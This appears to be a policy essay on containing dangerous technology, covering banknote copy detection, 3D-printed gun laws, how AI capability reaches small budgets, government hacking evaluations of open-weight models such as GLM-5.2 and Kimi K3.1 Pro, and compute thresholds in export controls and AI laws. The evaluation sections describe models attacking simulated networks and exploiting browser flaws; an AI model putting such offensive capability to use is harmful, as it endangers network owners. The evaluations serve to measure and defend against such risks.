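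### Banknotes: machines that refuse to copy

Forging a banknote used to require good materials and a skilled printer. According to Currency News, early issuers used watermarked paper that the public could not easily get, and later added intaglio printing, which leaves ridges of ink that people can feel. Colour copiers made it easy to reproduce at least the picture, and scanners and inkjet printers then let even a teenager with a home computer try it. The share of counterfeit notes found in the United States that were made with digital equipment rose from less than 1% in 1995 to about 40% in 2002.

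In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, set up a group to study colour copiers and scanners. In May 2000 their governors approved work on a system to stop people from counterfeiting banknotes with personal computers, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it. Several leading makers of computer hardware and software adopted the system voluntarily. The Deterrence Group now has 36 member central banks and note printers.

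The machines recognise a banknote by marks that the central bank includes for this purpose. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a colour copier would not copy a euro note, and traced this to a pattern of five small circles that many currencies share. The newer system, from 2004, uses a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, hidden in the note's artwork (Currency News). Around that time, users of the image editor Photoshop discovered that the latest version would not open pictures of banknotes, because its maker, Adobe, had added detection software that the central banks supplied.

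Many colour laser printers also leave a barely visible pattern of yellow dots on each page, which encodes the machine's serial number. This helps police trace a forged note. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one version in 2005, it objected that the dots could also identify the author of an anonymous political leaflet.

Meanwhile, central banks changed the notes so that copying the picture was no longer enough. The American $100 note of 1996 had ink that changes colour as the note tilts, and other countries added holograms or switched from paper to plastic. An ordinary printer cannot reproduce these features, so forgers need materials that are hard to get, as they did before copying became easy.

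Counterfeits have become much rarer in the two currencies below. The figures compare the number of counterfeits found in a year with the number of genuine notes in circulation:

| Currency | Year | Counterfeits per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 2004 | 470 |
| Canadian dollar | 2010 | about 35 |
| Euro | 2009 | about 65 |
| Euro | 2021 | 12 |
| Euro | 2024 | 18 |

It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the copiers and software. Canada began issuing notes with a holographic stripe in 2004, taught shop staff how to check them and gave the police more resources, at about the time detection spread. The low point in euro counterfeiting in 2021 came during the pandemic, when people used less cash. Detection also didn't end home forgery. In 2013, almost a decade after the Photoshop change, nearly 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States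 still came from inkjet or laser printers.

Redesigned notes and people checking their change therefore probably did more to limit counterfeiting than machines that detect banknotes. The machines may still have stopped many people who tried to copy a note out of curiosity or as a joke and would never have appeared in any statistics. A few successful forgeries also do limited harm. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says overall losses are generally small, although they fall entirely on whoever accepts the fake.

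### Could 3D printers refuse to print guns?

Two American states want 3D printers to block gun parts, much as central banks got copiers to block banknotes. The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026) reports that New York passed a law in May 2026 that bans selling printers without gun-blocking technology, except to buyers with firearms-industry licences, and bans distributing the design files. The software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) reports that the printer requirement will begin in 2029 at the earliest, and later if an expert panel finds it is not yet feasible.

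California's law, signed in September, is weaker than its sponsors first intended. Earlier versions would have made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns, and would have banned the sale of printers without it from December 2029. As CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows, the final version depends on ASTM International, a private organisation, publishing a technical standard. If ASTM has not published one by 1 July 2029, the state no longer has to check whether a standard exists.

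NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites printing professionals who say that the technology does not exist and nobody can build it. This is probably too strong, since recognising a known part seems feasible. An employee of Physna, which sells shape-search software, told ABC News that the method is mature, though the company has an interest in saying so. Recognising a part altered to avoid recognition is much harder. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, adds that gun parts often have the same shape as ordinary ones. A hand drill looks a little like a pistol, and if the software lets drills through, gun designers will make their parts look like drills.

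Copiers avoid this problem because central banks mark their notes. A copier has to recognize only a narrow set of designs, and the designers want it to succeed, whereas people who design illegal guns will try to keep printers from recognizing the parts. False alarms also do little harm with banknotes, since hardly anyone has a good reason to print an exact copy of one. But people use 3D printers for tools, artificial limbs and machine parts, so a check strict enough to catch disguised gun parts would block a lot of legitimate work.

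The central banks also had fewer companies to persuade. A small number of firms made most colour copiers, and Adobe dominated professional image editing. But many companies sell 3D printers, some for a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists build their own from free plans and run them on free software. Bill Decker, who chairs a trade association for 3D printing, supports the two states' laws but told ABC News that they will not work, because criminals will change their designs or print somewhere else.

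Encryption was even less suited to this kind of control. It runs on any computer, almost everybody needs it, and well-encrypted data looks like random numbers, so a machine cannot distinguish a bank transfer from a criminal's message. Printed guns fall somewhere in between. A blocking rule could plausibly stop an impulsive teenager with a new printer and a well-known design, but not a gang that makes guns to sell. The rule might still be worth having if false alarms are rare.

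California's law would also take a long time to have much effect. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the law exempts machines already in use, and that the number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million, by Decker's estimate. Central banks also had to deal with old copiers and software that lacked the check. They could keep changing the banknote until a copy no longer fooled a careful shopkeeper, but the police have no comparable way to make a printed gun stop working.

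## How AI capability reaches people with small budgets

Training an AI model takes thousands of chips that few organisations can afford, so the ability to train one is scarce, like enriched uranium. The finished model is a file that can be copied, like the plans for a printed gun. The second premise of the case for control is that the scarce input stays scarce. Whether this holds for AI depends on how fast training gets cheaper and how soon someone who has paid for it gives the file away.

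### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Training gets cheaper because chips do more operations per dollar and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues report that the number of operations AI chips do per dollar doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, a factor of 1.4 a year. In image recognition, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, the two trends would cut training costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. This explains nearly all of the drop in the cost of training the photo-labelling program mentioned earlier, which fell by a factor of 3.8 a year.

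Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget, including the largest, buys a better model each year. Suppose one developer can spend $100 million, another $1 million and a hobbyist $1,000, and none of them can yet train a model that breaks into company networks. As training gets cheaper, the richest developer will be able to train one first and the hobbyist last, by which time the richest developer will have a much better model.

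In practice the leaders pull further ahead than this because their budgets also grow. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4, so outsiders have to rediscover some of the methods that make training cheaper.

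The performance effect protects the public when the outcome depends on whose model is better. If a bank's model is better at recognising fraudulent messages than a criminal's model is at writing them, it doesn't matter much that the criminal's model would have been the best in the world two years ago. This works only if the leaders use their better models for defence, or let the bank use them.

But many harms depend on what the attacker's model can do, regardless of what models others have. A model that can help design a poison is just as helpful to a poisoner after a better model comes out, and the better model may not easily find a cure. The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task approaches its maximum. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so later progress has given the leaders almost no advantage at that task. In such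 cases, the leaders can still run more copies of their models, but otherwise the outcome depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

Some potentially dangerous models were never expensive to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. A strong gaming graphics card could do that in about 12 days. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could be crucial to developing biological weapons, although they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

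### How long until a hobbyist can train it?

Suppose a leader spends *C* dollars to train a model, a hobbyist has a budget of *B*, and the cost of reaching the same performance falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*g*ᵗ. The hobbyist can afford it when this equals *B*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from $100 million to $1,000 is a factor of 100,000. That takes about 10.5 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and 5 years if it falls tenfold.

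The answer depends heavily on *g*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates for language models. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. These figures cover only better methods, so they must be multiplied by the 1.4 for cheaper chips, assuming that older trend has continued.

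| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall in cost (*g*) | Years from $100 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's performance, 2020 to 2022 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Labelling photographs, 2017 to 2021 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for methods, with cheaper chips | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Amodei's guess for methods, with cheaper chips | 5.7 | 6.6 |

A wait of seven to ten years therefore seems reasonable. At a *g* of 4, a hobbyist with $10,000 instead of $1,000 waits only 1.7 years less, and a leader who spends $1 billion instead of $100 million lengthens the wait by the same amount.

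The real wait is probably longer, because the formula counts only the final training run, not failed experiments, and assumes the hobbyist has the data, the skill and the latest methods.

### What happened with GPT-2

GPT-2 is the best case for checking this because it is old enough and OpenAI tried to hold it back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model and released a small version, but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

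In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own version of it. They had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later estimated that the original training run had cost about $43,000. The formula therefore gives a wait of zero for anyone with $50,000. GPT-2 stayed scarce for those six months because outsiders had to want to copy it and had to rebuild the code and the collection of web pages that OpenAI had trained it on, not because of the money required.

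Money did matter for a hobbyist. In July 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 for $672, using eight rented chips for a day. In January 2026 he trained a model of about the same quality in three hours for $73. The cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of 2.5 a year, which is slower than any estimate in the table. If it had fallen fourfold a year, it would have reached $73 in the autumn of 2023, more than two years earlier. The decline may have been slower because few people work on making a small, outdated model cheaper, or because some newer methods help large models more. At a factor of 2.5 a year, a cost of $100 million would take 12.6 years to fall to $1,000.

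GPT-2's weights had been free to download since November 2019, so by the time a hobbyist could afford to train the model, hardly anyone needed to.

### Most people download

The gap between when a hobbyist can download a model and when they can train one is even wider for GPT-4. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train in early 2023, a hobbyist could train an equivalent in about 2031, at a *g* of 4. But Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, gives the original GPT-4 about 126 points and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, about 142. So anyone could download a considerably better model than GPT-4 about six years before a hobbyist could train its equivalent.

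How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is a much better guide to what hobbyists can do than the cost of training is. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, measures this lag for hacking. It tests an open-weight model, finds the closed model that did about equally well, and compares their release dates. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the latest ones.

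The range of 4 to 7 months comes mainly from one model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that the model has to break into step by step. On a range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them. But a criminal has to complete every step of a break-in, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

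Others have also measured the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but overall only about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's estimates since 2025. Its hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

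| Measured by | Published | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Checking furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The lag estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the lag doubled within a year. Easy tests show little of the lag. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, CAISI measured 98.6% for GLM-5.2 and 99.5% for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April. On CAISI's own private test, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on this test CAISI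 found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private tests deserve more weight. For difficult work, the lag is probably closer to six or seven months than to three.

All these figures also start from a closed model's release. Its developer had the model before then, so the delay from a capability's first appearance is somewhat longer.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

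The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. One test gave each model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measured how far it got towards exploiting them. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The best models achieved the most serious result, getting the target to run any code the attacker likes, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

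On the 20-hour network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leaders averaged 28.5. It still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two best closed models. A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry at little cost, as long as the failures don't alert anybody.

Improvement after that was fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new networks with better security. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the full attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version,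 Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. The results show that the two models are similar, but there were too few attempts to show that Kimi is better. Neither finished the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done.

Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks. Its successful attacks cost about $42 each. If the failed attempts cost as much, an attacker with the same success rate would pay about $140 per success. The networks had antivirus software and other basic protections (Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*), but nobody was defending them, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. So the test is good evidence about small, neglected networks but provides little evidence about a bank's.

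AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July. Even with a steady lag, open-weight models gain more dangerous capabilities over time, because the frontier keeps moving. In spring 2026 closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and by the end of the year an open-weight model had caught up with those models. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the capabilities of December 2026's best closed models to be available in open weights in 2027.

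### How much of the catching up is distillation?

American companies think their Chinese competitors owe part of this progress to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. How much of the progress came from distillation matters for containment, because a company can limit access to its own outputs but can't stop others from finding better methods.

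Epoch AI's data provides some indirect evidence for the companies' view. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the general index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5. At the rates given above, better methods would reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than two in that time, so they can't explain the whole difference. Distillation could explain much of the rest, but so could tuning to public tests or an error in the GPT-5 compute estimate, which Epoch labels speculative.

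The Decoder, a news site, suggests that distillation could also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a student model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking. It could match its teacher on ordinary tests without learning to write exploits. The testers in July had switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that Kimi's developers could hardly have copied.

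This is plausible, but the July result has a simpler explanation. The large jump in hacking ability had come only in April, and the normal lag is four to seven months, so a Chinese model would not have been expected to match it by July. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a June model, although the filters were presumably still in place. If blocking the outputs helps, it seems to delay the followers by a few months at most. That would fit Epoch AI's figures, which show a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, but the difference is small and the tests are not the same.

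The lag may still grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. The crackdown is limited, however, because once an open-weight model is good at something, anyone can train other models on its outputs, and no owner can cut off their access.

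### What it takes to run one

The best open-weight models can be downloaded, but they are too large to run on an ordinary computer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a machine with 25 GB of memory. Most of the model has to stay on disk, so it runs slowly. That speed might be enough for a single question, but an attack on a network can require a model to read and write tens of millions of words.

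Smaller models can run on a gaming computer. In its latest estimate, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. If the estimate still holds, a hobbyist at home is a few months behind someone who can run the largest open models.

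Few people need to accept that delay, because they can rent open-weight models from hosting companies. These companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one such company, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich. According to Epoch AI, the price of a token from a model of a given quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In AISI's tests, an attempt on the 20-hour network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into a working attack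 on Firefox users for about $1,000. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

A company that hosts a model sees what its customers ask the model to do, so it could refuse dangerous requests, just as a company that makes DNA to order can refuse dangerous orders. But a customer can also rent chips and install the model on them, and then nobody checks the requests unless the owner of the chips does.

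### The budget that matters is the publisher's

Hobbyists get strong models early only because a few companies spend millions on training and then publish the weights. Some have become less willing to publish them. According to Epoch AI's data, Meta, which gave away Llama 2, offers its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service, and Alibaba does the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek also stopped publishing, hobbyists would keep the models they already have, but they would wait much longer for the next ones.

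People with small budgets would only have to wait for the first organisation that can afford to train such a model and wants to give it away, not until they could train one themselves. *B* in the formula is then that organisation's budget. With a *g* of 4, someone with $1,000 would need 8.3 years to catch up with a $100 million model. A university consortium or a medium-sized company with $5 million would need about two years, even without distillation, and a competitor with $50 million would need only six months.

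## Limits set in computing power: supercomputer exports and AI training thresholds

Training a strong new model takes millions of dollars' worth of computing, so a government that wants to know who might publish one could look for organisations using that much. Officials can measure computing power, and there is no good measure of danger to use instead. For years the United States used a similar measure to decide which computers its companies could sell abroad, and many of the problems with AI thresholds first appeared in those export controls.

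### Supercomputers and the moving limit

Before the 1990s these export controls were fairly simple. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, that few supercomputers existed and American companies made almost all of them. Western governments coordinated their sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block one another's exports. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, also agreed to coordinate sales to other countries.

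The rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1992 a company needed a licence to export anything faster than 195 MTOPS. In 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers, according to how likely a computer was to end up in a weapons programme. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy practically nothing. Tier 2 covered South America, South Korea and others, and Tier 3 covered China, Russia, India, Pakistan and most of the Middle East. The table gives the fastest computer, in MTOPS, that a company could export to the two middle tiers without an individual licence:

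| Year | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 (before tiers) | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 (before tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for China and Russia rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, which means that it doubled about once a year.

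According to *High Performance Computers*, part of a 1999 US House Select Committee report on China's acquisition of American technology, a computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help to design nuclear warheads but was not necessary. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the 2,000 MTOPS level. A computer at that level was still just as useful to weapons designers, but it had become impossible to keep them from getting one.

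Computers also did not become dangerous at any particular speed. The House committee counted 192 uses of such computers in the US Defense Department, of which 61 needed less than 2,000 MTOPS and 22 needed more than 30,000. A country with data from real nuclear tests could model an advanced warhead on a machine of 400 to 10,000 MTOPS, but a country without such data would need more than a million.

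### Clusters, smugglers and a new unit

A limit on each machine does little if buyers can join machines together. By the 1990s commercial users commonly linked ordinary computers into *clusters*, which divide a large calculation among the machines. China built several fast computers from American chips, and the latest may have reached 10,000 MTOPS, about the same as the fastest machines the United States had licensed for sale there. The House committee noted that nobody had yet shown how much time and skill it would take to adapt major defence programs to clusters. The work of adapting them was an obstacle, but more practice with clusters would reduce it.

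Individual chips were also catching up with the limits. In 2002 a single Itanium processor reached 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them reached 190,000. That year's new limit for Tier 3 was also 190,000, so companies could sell the server to China. The General Accounting Office had already found that the Clinton administration raised the limits according to what was available on the market, without working out which military uses it wanted to prevent.

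Some buyers ignored the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers after the United States had refused to approve such exports. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Chinese military institute in Changsha got a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor in 1997 and had to return it. Until 1998, China did not let American officials check on computers after delivery. After that, they could confirm where a computer was, but not what it was calculating. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

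In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, agreed to replace MTOPS with weighted teraflops. The United States adopted the new unit in 2006. It counts only high-precision additions and multiplications, which matter most in scientific simulation, and is easier to calculate for machines with many processors. It also better distinguished supercomputers from fast office servers. But critics quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson objected that it only exchanged one measure of relative speed for another. A fixed threshold in teraflops goes out of date just as one in MTOPS does. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had concluded in 2001 that no single number could measure such systems adequately.

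The controls probably caused some delay. Soviet-bloc technology was in a woeful state when the bloc collapsed, which McLoughlin and Fergusson take as a sign of CoCom's effect, though central planning must also have contributed. Companies delivered 23 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China under the looser rules of 1996, then 123 in 1997, and planned to deliver 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Part of this increase is due to computers getting faster, but it suggests that the earlier rules had held back some sales. The controls were most useful for the most powerful computers. Complete three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion, which can partly replace testing, needed at least a million MTOPS, a hundred times as much as anything the United States had licensed for China by 1998.

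### The AI thresholds

AI training thresholds avoid the problem with clusters because they count the total operations used in training instead of the speed of a machine. Training a model on a thousand small computers takes just as many operations as training it on one large one. The thresholds also have a more modest purpose than the old export limits, because they impose duties instead of forbidding anyone to train a model.

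| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
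| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Exceeding the European threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but its rules for general-purpose models already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so it may struggle to use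 these powers on many models at once.

President Biden's 2023 order set a second, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training AlphaFold, the protein model mentioned earlier, took far less computing than even that. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

California then passed the first of the state laws. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), separates developers into two groups. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the developer must inform the authorities within 24 hours. Companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the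 state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

New York's amended law (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of these definitions. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that companies must register by 1 January 2027 and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced a special unit in November to enforce the law. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as the right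 starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

Under the two state laws, publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it, so the developer must publish the required report. The developer may then let anyone download the model. The public and the government can therefore learn about a danger from these reports while the dangerous model remains available to everyone.

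### Estimating whether a model is over the line

Engineers estimate the computing in pre-training with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the *active* parameters, for any one token, and only these count in the formula. Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3* gives a total of 753 billion parameters. Suppose that a model of about this size has 40 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Pre-training then takes

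6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If a data-centre chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $10 million buys about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 28% below the European threshold and about a fourteenth of the American ones, so a company could spend $10 million on a training run without reaching any of them.

The estimate depends heavily on how many of the model's parameters are used for each token. If all 753 billion were used, the same training would take 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceed every threshold in the table. Developers use fewer to save money, but this also keeps their models below the legal thresholds. The estimate also depends on the number of training tokens, which companies often keep secret. An outsider who guessed 45 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion would conclude that the model was over the European threshold. Regulators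 therefore depend on developers to report honestly, unless they can inspect the records.

### What a threshold can find

A threshold is most useful for finding the few developers likely to reach a new capability first. If the best models need more than 10²⁶ FLOP, only a few companies can afford to train one, and a government can concentrate on them. Developers know before training roughly how much computing power they will use, so they can find out which duties will apply. Universities and small companies don't have to do any paperwork. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the literature and concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening but not enough on their own.

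A threshold constrains later developers much less, because they need less computing to reach the same capability. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods reduce the requirement by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Epoch AI estimated, developers could reach the same capability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after a little over two years. None of the four rules would then apply automatically. The leaders would meanwhile be training larger models, so a fixed threshold would still cover the newest capabilities but miss more and more of the older ones.

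California's legislators included a finding in their law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law. The current law gives them information about the leading companies, which might help them write the next one.

### Ways to stay under the line

Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an already trained model, or give a model more computing time to answer. They may do any of these to save money, without trying to avoid the law.

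GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add to a model's abilities. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its developer, Z.ai, attributes every improvement to post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai reports that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased post-training. Even a developer who knows exactly how much computing power went into a model can be surprised by what the model can do.

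The California and New York laws count fine-tuning and other post-training towards the 10²⁶ operations. This closes a loophole but often adds little to the total. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Prolonged training that rewards a model for correct answers can take much more. The model in the estimate above would cross the European threshold if its post-training used 39% as much computing as its pre-training.

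None of the thresholds counts the computing used for *inference*, which means running a model after training. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts or reason at length. If a model succeeds at an attack one time in ten and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. With 40 billion active parameters and 50 million tokens per attempt, all twenty attempts take about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a 90,000th of the computing used in the model's pre-training. Repetition helps only if the attacker can recognise a success and tolerate the failures.

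*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests including inference in any measure of a model's performance. This makes sense for a company that runs its own model as a service, but it is much harder for an open-weight model because the developer cannot know in advance how long other people will run it.

Distillation has a similar effect. The student model may learn from a teacher that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. However, the two state laws' definitions do not mention distillation, and a student trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher. If only the student's own training counts, a developer can get some of the benefits of a very large training run without coming near the threshold.

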